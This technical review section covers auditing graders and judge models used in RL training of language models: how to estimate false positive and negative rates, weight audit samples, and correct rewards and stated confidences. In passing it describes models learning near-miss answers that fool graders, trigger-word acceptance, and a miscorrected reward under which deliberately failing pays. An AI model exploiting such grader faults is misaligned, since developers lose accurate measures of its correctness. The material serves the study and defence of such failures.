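Sampling by verdict does not measure α and β directly. It measures f, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and g, the share of rejected answers that are correct. Suppose a grader accepts 7,000 of 10,000 answers and people label 200 answers from each group. They find 10 wrong answers among the accepted ones and 60 correct answers among the rejected ones, so f is 5% and g is 30%. Applying these shares to the full groups gives this table:

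| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 6,650 | 350 | 7,000 |
| Rejected | 900 | 2,100 | 3,000 |
| Total | 7,550 | 2,450 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate α is 350/2,450, or 14.3%. The false negative rate β is 900/7,550, or 11.9%, and J is 0.74. Without weighting the 400 labels, the auditor would have estimated α as 10/150, or 6.7%, about half the correct value, and β as 60/250, or 24%, about twice the correct value.

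With s for the share of all answers that the grader accepts, the general formulas are

α = sf / [sf + (1 − s)(1 − g)]

β = (1 − s)g / [(1 − s)g + s(1 − f)]

The grader has already judged every answer, so calculating s requires no human labels, but s has a large effect on the result. Feng and colleagues estimated that about 4% of the sampled answers labeled correct in EVOUNA were wrong and about 30% of those labeled incorrect were right. These shares are almost the same as in the table, but Feng and colleagues' weighted counts give an α of 6.5% and a β of 22.5%. These rates differ from the table's because their sample had about equal numbers of answers with each EVOUNA label, whereas the grader in the table accepts 70%.

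Published audits often report f, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, under a name that suggests α, the share of wrong answers that are accepted. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* calls f its "false-acceptance rate". *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* reports a "false-accept rate" of 2.0% because 2 of 101 accepted counterexamples were invalid. Of the 76 rejected ones, 74 were invalid. With those shares, α would be about 0.2% if the checker accepted 10% of all counterexamples and about 15% if it accepted 90%.

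The intervals for f and g also have to be converted into intervals for α and β. In the worked example, the 95% interval for f runs from 2.7% to 9.0%, so even if g were known exactly, α could be anywhere between 8% and 23%. To include the uncertainty in both f and g, an auditor can resample the labelled answers with replacement within each verdict group, recompute α and β, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the α values is the interval for α, and the same goes for β.

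Overall agreement between grader and labellers is a poor substitute for the two error rates. If a model is right 80% of the time, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the labellers on 80% of answers, but its J is zero. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), language models judged each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, but accepting every answer would have been right 80.5% of the time, because GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* therefore recommends reporting both error rates and J with confidence intervals, along with the size and design of the audit. Some papers give the same information as sensitivity (1 − β) and specificity (1 − α). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses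 these terms and notes that evaluations with judge models typically report a single accuracy estimate without a confidence interval.

An audit also needs a rule for missing verdicts. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested several mathematics checkers and found one whose verdicts were all correct but which returned no verdict on 12.7% of inputs. If the training code treats a missing verdict as a rejection, any correct answers that received no verdict count towards β.

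### What a 60-answer audit can settle

In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) used a judge model to grade answers in an experiment on combining several models' outputs. Two raters labelled 60 of the graded answers without seeing the judge's decisions. They disagreed on eight, which they then adjudicated.

| | Correct (human label) | Wrong (human label) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 16 | 0 |
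| Judge rejected | 10 | 34 |

The judge rejected 10 of 26 correct answers and accepted none of the 34 wrong ones. The estimates are therefore 38% for β and 0% for α, but both are very uncertain. A suitable interval for small samples is the Wilson interval. For an observed share x among n labels, its ends are

[x + z²/2n ± z√(x(1 − x)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler textbook interval, x ± z√(x(1 − x)/n), has zero width when the labellers find no errors, as if the audit had proved that there are none. The Wilson interval runs from 22% to 57% for β and from 0% to 10% for α.

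This range is too wide to be of much use for confidence training. If errors are random, the judge accepts an answer that has a 90% chance of being correct with probability α + 0.9J. This probability is also the confidence that earns the highest reward, and values of α and β within these intervals put it anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.71. The audit does show that the judge rejects a considerable share of the correct answers in this sample.

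These rates and intervals are not estimates for all the answers that the judge graded, because Kim drew 12 answers from each of five parts of the experiment, regardless of each part's size, and published no weights for combining them. Kim therefore left the main results uncorrected.

### How many labels an audit needs

If a grader makes an error on a share r of answers, the chance that a random sample of n human-labeled answers contains no grader errors is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. So if an audit finds no errors in 300 labeled answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the grader's error rate is about 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors found, the limit is roughly 3/n.

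Only wrong answers count towards the sample size for estimating α, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. If the model is right 75% of the time, 300 random labels include about 75 wrong answers. Finding no false positives among them rules out only values of α above about 4%. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* reports no evidence that the model had learned to fool its checkers, but the audit included only 101 accepted counterexamples, so it could have missed a trick that appeared in up to 3% of accepted answers.

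Random sampling is a slow way to find rare faults. If a fault affects one answer in 1,000, an auditor needs to label about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Feng and colleagues' two annotators reported spending 670 and 415 minutes on 400 short factual answers. At that pace, 3,000 answers would take them about 136 hours in total, and one example would not show how common the fault is. Training can also make a rare fault common, as it did when Egashira and colleagues' models learned to produce near misses, so a single early audit is not enough.

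Measuring the rate of a known kind of error also takes many labels. To estimate a rate near 10% to within 3 percentage points, an auditor needs about 380 labels from the relevant group (correct answers for β, wrong answers for α). Halving the margin takes four times as many. These numbers apply separately to each slice for which the audit reports a rate.

### Choosing which answers to label

Most randomly chosen answers are easy to grade, so labelling them uncovers few errors. An auditor can find more by running several graders on every answer and labelling those on which they disagree. Feng and colleagues did this with 998 EVOUNA answers, comparing their grader with three judge models that were given only the reference answers. They counted an answer as disputed if their grader's score and any judge's score differed by at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 or fell on opposite sides of 0.5,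 or if a score was missing. They labelled all 167 disputed answers and 233 drawn at random from the other 831.

Disputed answers are heavily overrepresented in the 400 labels. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by giving each answer a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. Disputed answers were certain to be selected, so each has a weight of 1, while the 233 others each represent about 3.6 answers in the full set. Suppose a grader misjudges 50 of the disputed answers and 10 of the others. Its raw error rate is 60/400, or 15%, but its weighted rate is (50 + 10 × 3.6)/998, or 8.6%. In Feng and colleagues' audit, leaving out the weights would have nearly doubled the measured error of their own grader, from 0.077 to 0.146.

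The sample needs a random part because graders can agree on the same mistake, and an auditor who labels only disputed answers never sees those shared mistakes. The random part can still miss some. If the annotators had found no errors among the 233 agreed answers, about 11 of the 831 could still have been misgraded.

An auditor can also group answers by stated confidence before choosing which ones to label. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions into bands of confidence, drew a random sample from each band and weighted each result by the size of its band. The estimate is valid even when the confidence is badly calibrated, because the confidence only determines how the answers are sorted. They simulated 5,000 audits for each design, using the answer key in place of human labels. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 points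 when every band got the same number of labels, and 2.46 points when larger bands got proportionally more. Most answers fell into a few bands, so equal allocation put too many labels in small bands that hardly affect the overall estimate.

Choi and colleagues used this sampling to estimate a model's accuracy, but it also works for estimating a grader's error rates, f and g. In confidence training, it can also show whether the grader is more lenient with answers that the model states confidently. That comparison requires enough labels in each of the small bands, even if the overall estimate becomes less precise.

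It also helps to spend more labels where the grader is weak. Jane Paik Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, considers studies in which a judge rates every item and people rate some of them. The required number of human ratings depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings explain. Let n* be the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without a judge, N the number of items that the judge rates, and π the fraction that people also rate. Then

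N/n* = 1 + (1 − π)(1 − R²)/π

For n* = 200, R² = 0.7 and N = 2,000, people need to rate 65 items. In another example, 1,000 items are split equally into two groups, and the judge's R² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. People can match the precision of 200 human ratings by rating 33 items from the group where the judge is strong and 61 from the group where it is weak, 94 in all. Rating 150 items from the strong group and 45 from the weak one gives the same precision but takes 195 ratings.

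But that second plan is unusually wasteful. By the same formula, sampling both groups at one rate would take about 101 ratings, only 7 more than the best plan. Jane Paik Kim reports savings of at most 12.9% over uniform sampling, and R² has to come from a pilot study. So labelling more answers where the grader is weak saves only a little work on the overall estimate. A stronger reason to do it is to get a usable error rate for the answers most likely to mislead the training.

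### How the sample and the slices change the result

Auditing hard cases is good for finding faults but can mislead about how often they occur. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. Six models responded under six prompt conditions. One audit covered 550 responses, deliberately weighted towards hard cases, while another covered 48 responses from each condition, split equally among the models.

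Precision in this study is the share of flagged responses that contained an unsupported claim. Under a neutral prompt that asked the model to reconsider, the same scorer had a precision of 0.667 in the hard-case audit and 0.958 in the balanced one. Precision depends on the scorer's error rates and on the share of responses that contain unsupported claims. A scorer that catches 90% of responses with unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the rest has a precision of 0.90 if half of all responses contain such claims, but 0.50 if one in ten does. The scorer can also have higher error rates on hard cases.

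In the balanced audit, the scorer did well overall, with an F1 score of 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% in one condition (1 error among 38 good responses) to 33.3% in another (7 among 21). A test across all six conditions could not rule out that the true rates were equal. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between two conditions would require about 292 good responses from each. The reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, so the study measures disagreement between automatic graders and does not establish which was right.

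A scorer can create an apparent effect if its error rates differ between the conditions being compared. On 300 model-question pairs, telling the model it surely knew the answer raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over the neutral prompt, according to the scorer's labels. By the reference labels, the increase was only 2.3 points, with an interval that includes zero. The same could happen when comparing models before and after confidence training if training changes how they phrase their answers.

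Results by slice can also show where a grader needs repair. *Where the Verifier Fails* reports how often mathematics checkers reject equivalent rewrites of a correct answer, broken down by kind of notation. This test needs no human labels, but a trained model may rarely write some of these forms. One string-based checker rejected 4.4% of rewrites that differed in spacing, 25.4% of those with fractions and 35.1% of those with square roots. Another rejected 50.0% of the spacing rewrites. An average over all forms would hide that the two checkers need different repairs.

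If an audit includes extra risky cases, it should report them separately. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes an audit of 200 decisions by a grader of scientific computing tasks. The grader agreed with the human labels on 98.4% of the 184 ordinary cases and on 15 of the 16 that the researchers had added because they looked risky. Sixteen cases are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but the remaining errors suggest that the grader is weakest on numerical tolerances and geometric equivalence.

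### Errors in the human labels

Errors in the human labels can make a good grader look bad. Suppose a grader makes no mistakes, 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the labellers mislabel 5% of answers in each direction. They mark 40 correct answers as wrong and 10 wrong answers as correct. By their labels, 230 answers are wrong and the grader accepted 40 of them, so its α appears to be 17%. This overestimate grows as the model improves, because there are fewer wrong answers but just as many correct answers mislabelled as wrong.

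Choi and colleagues show that the true rates can be recovered if the labellers' error rates are known and, given whether the answer is correct, their mistakes are independent of the grader's. With one fallible label per answer and no information about the labellers' reliability, the true rates cannot be determined, however many answers people label.

If labellers and grader make the same mistakes, the audit underestimates the grader's error. Suppose the grader accepts 30 of 200 wrong answers and the labellers accept the same 30. The true α is 15%, but the audit's estimate is zero. This can happen when the labellers and grader use the same reference answers. In Feng and colleagues' earlier development data, annotators judged 26 answers factually correct that EVOUNA had labelled incorrect. Judge models that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3 out of 1. An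 audit that used EVOUNA's labels as the truth would have counted those low scores as good grading.

Feng and colleagues reduced this risk by showing annotators only the question and the answer. The annotators looked up the facts themselves, recorded a source for each label and were told not to use language models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a weaker check of 150 graded responses. The review form hid the automatic verdicts but showed the accepted reference answers, and ChatGPT proposed every label before one person reviewed it. The paper calls this AI-assisted review rather than agreement between independent annotators. If ChatGPT and the reference list both had the same wrong answer, the reviewer could easily have approved it.

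Disagreement between labellers shows which answers are hard to judge, but not which label is right. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Feng and colleagues' labellers reached 0.85 on the randomly chosen answers but only 0.50 on the disputed ones. Disagreement sampling therefore selects the answers that people label least reliably.

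One of Feng and colleagues' two annotators was also stricter, marking 113 answers as incorrect compared with the other's 88. An auditor can test how much such differences matter by resolving every disagreement in favour of each annotator in turn. For one judge model, the average of its error on correct and wrong answers was 0.126 with the first annotator's labels and 0.128 with the second's. When Feng and colleagues dropped all 44 disagreements, this average fell to 0.101. Leaving out contested answers makes a grader look better because those answers are also hard for the grader.

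### Faults that no slice covers

An audit can compare error rates only across features that someone has recorded. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether an answer contains a unit or a list, produce 1,024 combinations, so a 400-answer audit would leave most combinations without any labels. A grader that accepts anything containing a particular word may look accurate in every group by subject, length and answer type, as long as the model seldom writes that word.

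Reading the grader's individual mistakes can suggest slices nobody had planned to check. All ten false negatives in Donghwan Kim's audit were answers to questions from one benchmark, FRAMES, and involved paraphrases, alternative names or equivalent units. Such a pattern needs to be confirmed on new answers, because people notice it only after seeing the errors.

An audit reveals systematic errors only in the answers that people label and the features that they compare. It doesn't change the reward, so even a precisely measured error will keep distorting the model's confidence until someone fixes the grader, adjusts the rewards or removes the affected questions.

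## Correcting rewards and confidences with the audit's error rates

Developers can use an audit's estimates of α and β to correct the model's measured accuracy, the reward it trains on, or the finished model's stated confidences. Each correction reverses the formula s = α + Jp, where s is the chance that the grader accepts an answer and p is the chance that the answer is correct. The formula holds for random errors. If errors are systematic, correcting every answer with the same pair of rates can make some confidences worse.

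Researchers have tested the accuracy correction, and a related reward correction in accuracy-only training. The corrected confidence reward and the conversion of learned confidences follow from the formulas above, but none of the studies cited here has tried either on a language model.

### Measured accuracy

If a grader accepts a share s of all answers, the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is

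(s − α) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to judge models. The grader in the earlier audit example had an α of 14.3%, a β of 11.9% and a J of 0.738. If it accepts 80% of the answers in a later batch, the corrected accuracy is (0.80 − 0.143)/0.738, or 89%. The correction is valid even if the share of correct answers differs between the audit and the later batch, as long as the two error rates stay the same.

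Writing A for the corrected accuracy, n for the number of graded answers, and m₀ and m₁ for the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the audit, the approximate 95% interval is

A ± (1.96/J) × √[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − A)²α(1 − α)/m₀ + A²β(1 − β)/m₁]

The paper's recommended version also adds one success and one failure to each group of human labels and shifts the centre slightly, which matters in small audits. The formula treats the labelled answers as random samples of the correct and wrong answers, so an audit that sampled by the grader's verdict needs the resampling method described earlier.

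Grading more answers shrinks only the first term under the square root. Suppose α is 0.30, β is 0.10 and the grader accepts 70% of a very large batch. The corrected accuracy is 67%, and with human labels for 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the interval is still about 8 points either way. The mix of correct and incorrect answers that gives the narrowest interval depends on the accuracy. With the same error rates and an accuracy of 90%, the best mix is about 85% correct answers. The paper suggests a pilot of about ten labels of each kind to find a good mix.

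### The confidence reward

The simplified form of the RLCR reward, 2qv − q², is linear in v. Replacing v with a quantity whose average is p therefore gives the same expected reward as an error-free grader. Under random errors, (v − α)/J has that average, so the corrected reward is

2q(v − α)/J − q²

Its expected value is 2qp − q², or p² − (q − p)². The best confidence is again the true probability p.

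The formula has to be simplified before v is replaced with (v − α)/J, because the simplification relies on v² = v, and the replacement does not equal its own square. If the replacement came first, the expected reward for an honest confidence under the strict string match, where α is 0 and β is 0.42, would be p² − 0.72p. This is negative when p is below about 0.72, so on most hard questions the model would earn more by deliberately failing and stating a confidence of 0.

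The next table applies the correction to the four responses from the first section, using the judge model with an α of 0.336 and a β of 0.162. After correction, an accepted answer counts as 1.32 instead of 1, and a rejected one as −0.67 instead of 0.

| Verdict | Stated confidence | Original reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.57 |
| Accepted | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
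| Rejected | 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.31 |
| Rejected | 0.9 | −0.81 | −2.01 |

Stating a confidence of 0.9 instead of 0.2 now raises the reward by 1.08 if the judge accepts the answer and lowers it by 1.71 if the judge rejects it. Stating 0.9 therefore gives a higher expected reward only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 0.61. This judge has a 0.61 chance of accepting an answer whose probability of being correct is 0.55, and 0.55 is the threshold that an error-free grader would set.

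In accuracy-only training, the same replacement would change almost nothing, because the update already removes α when it subtracts the group average. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) also derives this result. Many versions of the update then divide by the spread of rewards within the group, which cancels the scaling by J, so rewards of 1.32 and −0.67 produce the same update as 1 and 0. In the confidence reward, α multiplies q, so the correction still affects the update.

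The correction makes rewards noisier. The variance of the corrected verdict is s(1 − s)/J², compared with p(1 − p) for an error-free grader. For an answer with p = 0.9, measuring the expected reward as precisely as with an error-free grader would take about 8 times as many verdicts with the strict string match and about 7 times as many with the judge model. If the grader flips 40% of verdicts at random, J is 0.2 and the factor is about 68.

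The logarithmic score that Bani-Harouni and colleagues use is also linear in the verdict, so the same replacement gives the right expected score. But when the corrected verdict for a rejected answer is below 0, the reward grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0. A developer would have to restrict the range of confidences to keep the reward finite.

### The finished model's confidences

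Instead of changing the reward, a developer can train on the uncorrected verdicts and convert the result. A fully trained model states q = s, so the probability of being correct is

(q − α) / J

A model trained with the strict string match states a confidence of 0.52 for an answer that is 90% likely to be right, and dividing by 0.58 restores 0.90. The conversion adds no noise to training, and the developer can repeat it whenever a better audit becomes available. If the grading errors are random, the conversion also loses nothing, because the uncorrected reward already favours the answer most likely to be correct.

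Image classification provides a precedent. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, recovers calibrated confidences from wrongly labelled medical images by modelling how the wrong labels arise. He also finds that label errors disturb calibration more than they disturb the network's training. His methods adjust a classifier's probabilities after training, whereas a language model learns through rewards what confidence to state.

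The conversion fails if training stopped before q reached s. Suppose a model still writes 0.90 for answers that the string match accepts 52% of the time. Dividing by 0.58 gives 1.55, which is not a probability. A developer should first compare the stated confidences with the observed acceptance rates and, if they differ, fit a curve that maps q to the acceptance rate. This step needs no human labels, since only the conversion from acceptance to correctness depends on the audit.

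Errors in the audit also carry over to the corrected rewards and confidences. Donghwan Kim's 60-answer audit narrowed β only to between 22% and 57%. Even if α is zero, a learned confidence of 0.50 could correspond to a true probability anywhere from 0.64 to 1.

### Two slices with different error rates

Suppose a model answers two equally common types of question, and its answers to both have a probability p of 0.8 of being correct. The grader never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects 5% of correct answers of one type and 50% of the other, perhaps because the second type has many equivalent notations. If the model can tell the types apart, it learns to state a confidence of 0.76 for the first and 0.40 for the second. An audit that pools the two types gives a β, the rate at which correct answers are rejected, of 0.275.

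| | Type with β = 0.05 | Type with β = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Learned confidence | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Corrected with the pooled rate | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| Corrected with each type's own rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The pooled correction leaves one type underconfident and makes the other, which has the lower grader error rate, overconfident. The overconfident type's confidence is capped at 1, although one in five of its answers is wrong. Before the correction, its confidence was off by only 0.04. The average confidence across both types before capping is exactly 0.80, so checking that average would not reveal the problem. The expected Brier score improves overall, from 0.241 to 0.211, but worsens from 0.162 to 0.200 for the overconfident type.

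If the model can't tell the two types apart, the pooled rate is the right one to use. The model then states the average acceptance rate, 0.58, for both types, and dividing by the pooled rate of 0.725 gives 0.80. Dividing by each type's own rate would give 0.61 and 1.16. So before correcting by slice, a developer has to check that the model's confidence matches the acceptance rate within each slice, which requires only the verdicts.

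When slices are defined by the answer instead of the question, the grader's errors can also change which answer the model gives. In the earlier example, answer A was right 30% of the time but accepted 80% of the time, while answer B was right 60% of the time and accepted 60% of the time. Converting the finished model's confidence can lower A's from 0.80 to 0.30, but the model still gives A. Correcting the reward by slice makes B the better choice. If the grader accepts every correct answer in A's form, its α for that form is 0.71, so an accepted answer counts as 1 and a rejected one as −2.5. The best expected rewards are then 0.09 for A and 0.36 for B, the same as with an error-free grader.

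This correction stops working when J reaches zero. If a grader accepts everything that contains a trigger word, rejected answers are just as likely to be correct as accepted ones. No formula can then recover from the verdicts which answers are correct, so the developer has to change the grader.

### Small audits and bounded error rates

Correcting by slice requires a usable estimate of the grader's error rates for every slice. With 50 labelled correct answers, a β of 0.50 has a 95% margin of about 14 points, so a learned confidence of 0.40 converts to anything from 0.63 to 1.11. With 400 such labels, the range is still 0.73 to 0.89.

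Restricting the error rates to plausible values can improve estimates made from few human labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's failure rate together with the judge's two error rates. They choose the three values that best fit both a small set with human labels and a much larger set with only the judge's verdicts. They keep each error rate within a 75% credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with 75% probability given the human labels. Without these limits, the fit can settle on an implausible error rate when human labels are scarce.

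The restriction reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that use no slices. A version with separate error rates for answers grouped by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The typical error therefore fell by at most roughly 5% and 16%, respectively. The gains were largest when there were the fewest human labels.

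The limits introduce a bias whenever the true rate lies outside them, which should happen for about one rate in four with 75% intervals. Kim's audit, for example, found no false positives among 34 wrong answers. An interval built in this way that leaves out equal probability at each end runs from about 0.4% to 5.8%, so it excludes zero even for a rule that never accepts a wrong answer, though this bias would be small. A systematic error within a slice is more harmful, because narrower limits on a pooled rate only make the wrong correction more precise.

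### Tests in accuracy-only training

Cai and colleagues tested two ways to correct the reward in reinforcement learning. One, the backward correction, replaces v with (v − α)/J. It requires both error rates and, like the corrected confidence reward, becomes noisy when J is small.

Their forward correction requires only β. It multiplies each response's update by β if the grader accepts the answer and by β − 1 if the grader rejects it. If the grader rejects 20% of correct answers (β = 0.2) and accepts 10% of wrong ones (α = 0.1), these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct answer and −0.7, or −J, for a wrong one. On average, the update only pushes the model away from wrong answers, which moves it in the same direction as rewarding correct ones.

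To estimate β during training, Cai and colleagues sent a random sample of the rule checker's rejections to TinyV, a judge model with 1.5 billion parameters. Suppose the rule accepts 600 of 1,000 answers and TinyV rechecks 40 of the 400 rejections. If TinyV accepts 6, about 60 of the 400 rejections were mistakes, so β is about 60/660, or 9%. The estimate assumes that neither grader accepts wrong answers. If the second judge had the error rates of the one measured on MATH-500, the same batch would give an estimate of about 22%.

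In tests with random injected errors, both corrections brought accuracy close to the level reached by training with error-free rewards. A wrong estimate of β hardly affected the forward correction. The backward correction got worse when the estimated rates were too high, because overestimating them makes the assumed J too small.

The corrections also helped in the simulation described earlier, where the false negative rate depended on the answer's format. A small Qwen mathematics model averaged 20.3% on six benchmarks before training and 17.6% after training on the faulty rewards. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. So a correction that ignores slices can still improve accuracy, even though the two-slice example shows that it would misstate confidence.

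With natural errors, the gains were smaller. The table gives the average accuracy on the same six benchmarks.

| Model | Rule checker | Judge alone | Rule, then second check | Second check and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
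| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule checker. El Mansouri and colleagues report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming, using reward models whose error rates they estimated from data.

It is unclear how much of these gains comes from removing the grader's error. The forward weight is the verdict minus a constant, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a constant makes no difference on average in an idealized update. They also replaced the usual group normalization because it would cancel either correction, so their corrected runs use a different kind of update as well. In tests with injected errors, El Mansouri and colleagues found that one model was more accurate with the correction than with error-free rewards. Removing errors alone can't explain this, and they suggest that the correction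 also has a regularizing effect.

The forward correction needs both α and β for confidence rewards, because α does not cancel there. A developer can leave α out only if it is close enough to zero.

### Wrong references that match the model's mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found a kind of error that the forward correction could not handle, even when given the true error rates. They collected answers to mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that seemed wrong, removed those that turned out to be correct, and trained the same model with the rest as half of its reference answers.

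The correction made little difference. It was one of five modified algorithms, none of which improved on ordinary training by more than 2 points on every benchmark. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on correct references.

This is probably because such errors reverse the reward on the affected questions. When the stored answer is the model's own mistake, the grader accepts that mistake and rejects the correct answer. Suppose α is 0.10 and β is 0.50 across all questions, so J is 0.4. The backward correction would then give the mistake a reward of 2.25 and the correct answer a reward of −0.25, widening the gap in favor of the mistake from 1 to 2.5. The model also finds these mistakes easily. In a run where every reference was wrong, its average reward was 149% higher than with correct references.

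Naturally occurring mistakes in reference answers gave a similar result. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the corrected examples gave 5.7 to 12.1 points higher accuracy than training on the originals. Models trained on the originals with the forward correction were still 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on the corrected examples, and one did significantly worse than it did without the forward correction.

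The effect on confidence training would probably be at least as bad. If the model makes its usual mistake and the stored reference answer contains the same mistake, the reward trains the model to state high confidence in it. The conversion formula cannot single out the affected questions, because it uses an average error rate.

### Error rates that differ between models

A correction can also fail when its error rates come from an audit of a different model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested this by using one set of error rates for both Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen with Mistral Large as the judge, and 0.18 and 0.53 with Gemma 4 31B as the judge. Correcting with shared rates reversed the comparison, making the less accurate model appear better with high apparent confidence.

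In a made-up example, model A is right 70% of the time and model B 65%. The grader accepts 30% of wrong answers from both models (α = 0.30), but it rejects 10% of A's correct answers and only 2% of B's. As a result, it accepts 72.0% of A's answers and 74.2% of B's. Applying A's error rates to both gives corrected accuracies of 70.0% and 73.7%, so B appears 3.7 points better than A when it is 5 points worse. Labeling more of A's answers would narrow the interval around this false result but not correct it.

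The size of the bias is proportional to 1/J. In a simulation where one model's J was 0.3 and the other's 0.6, correcting the scores with shared error rates produced a larger bias than leaving them uncorrected. The paper recommends measuring J for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the models should not share error rates. An interval that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing them, because a small audit can easily miss a real difference.

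A model before and after training can differ in the same way. Suppose an early audit finds an α of 0.30 and a β of 0.10, and the model is right 70% of the time. The model then learns a style that raises α to 0.40 without making more of its answers correct. The grader's acceptance rate rises from 72% to 75%, and the old correction gives an accuracy of 75%, although the true accuracy is still 70%. If the same correction were applied to stated confidences, the corrected confidences would be too high for every answer that might be wrong, with the largest error, 0.17, for answers that are certain to be wrong.

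In Egashira and colleagues' near-miss experiment, the error rates changed so quickly that a correction based on the starting rates would have been useless within about 50 steps. Correcting the reward therefore requires new rates from repeated audits of the model during training.

### Repairing the grader instead

Correction changes only the weight of a wrong verdict. Repairing the verdict also works for systematic errors and reduces the noise that correction adds. In the pilot by Feng and colleagues, accepting any answer that contained a reference answer changed α from 0 to about 0.08 and β from 0.42 to 0.17. For an answer with a p of 0.9, a corrected reward would then need about 3.5 times as many verdicts as an error-free one, instead of 8 times as many. This α is based on only 2 errors among 26 wrong answers.

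Some grading rules are easy to repair. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which spacing and punctuation caused 93.0% of one mathematics checker's wrong rejections of equivalent answers. A few lines of code could remove most of these errors for every question at once, without an estimate of the error rate. Gupta and Joshi also report that in Zhang's programming tasks, fixing the 18 worst test sets removed about half of the false positives.

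Wrong references take more work to correct because each one affects only its own question. For the BIRD examples, one person proposed each correction and a second checked it independently. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy for wrong references other than checking them again.

Sending rejected answers to a second judge can lower J, because the judge accepts some wrong answers as well as recovering some correct ones. J rises only if the share of all correct answers that the judge recovers exceeds the share of all wrong answers that it newly accepts. For example, the rule checker has an α of 0 and a β of 0.104, and the judge has an α of 0.336 and a β of 0.162. If the judge has the same error rates on the rejected answers, adding it after the rule checker lowers β to about 0.02 but raises α to 0.336, so J drops from 0.90 to 0.65. The learned confidence for an answer with a p of 0.9 improves from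 0.81 to 0.92, but for an answer with a p of 0.1 it worsens from 0.09 to 0.40.

The training results are mixed. In Cai and colleagues' table, the second check alone beat the rule checker for only one of four models. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which TinyV, used in the same way, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. They note that this study does not report TinyV's false positive rate, which a developer would need to know before using such a check in confidence training.

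## Verifying answers without a reference answer

A grader that uses no stored reference avoids the systematic errors that wrong or incomplete references cause. It also allows training on questions without stored answers. However, its verdicts depend on a model's knowledge or reasoning, so that model's mistakes replace those in the references.

There are four main procedures:

- A judge model reads the question and the answer and decides whether the answer is correct.
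- A judge model solves the question itself and accepts the answer only if it matches its own.
- A program retrieves evidence, such as encyclopedia passages, and a judge model compares the answer with it.
- The model in training answers the same question many times, and its most common answer serves as the reference.

Almost all the evidence comes from evaluation or from training that rewards only accepted answers. The effects on stated confidence described below follow from the formula s = α + Jp, which treats errors as random within the group of answers being considered.

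### Judging the answer as shown

A judge's ability to detect wrong answers depends heavily on which model wrote them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions without seeing the known answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the wrong solutions from both models covered the same problems.

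Weak models often contradict themselves or make other errors that a judge can spot in the text. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

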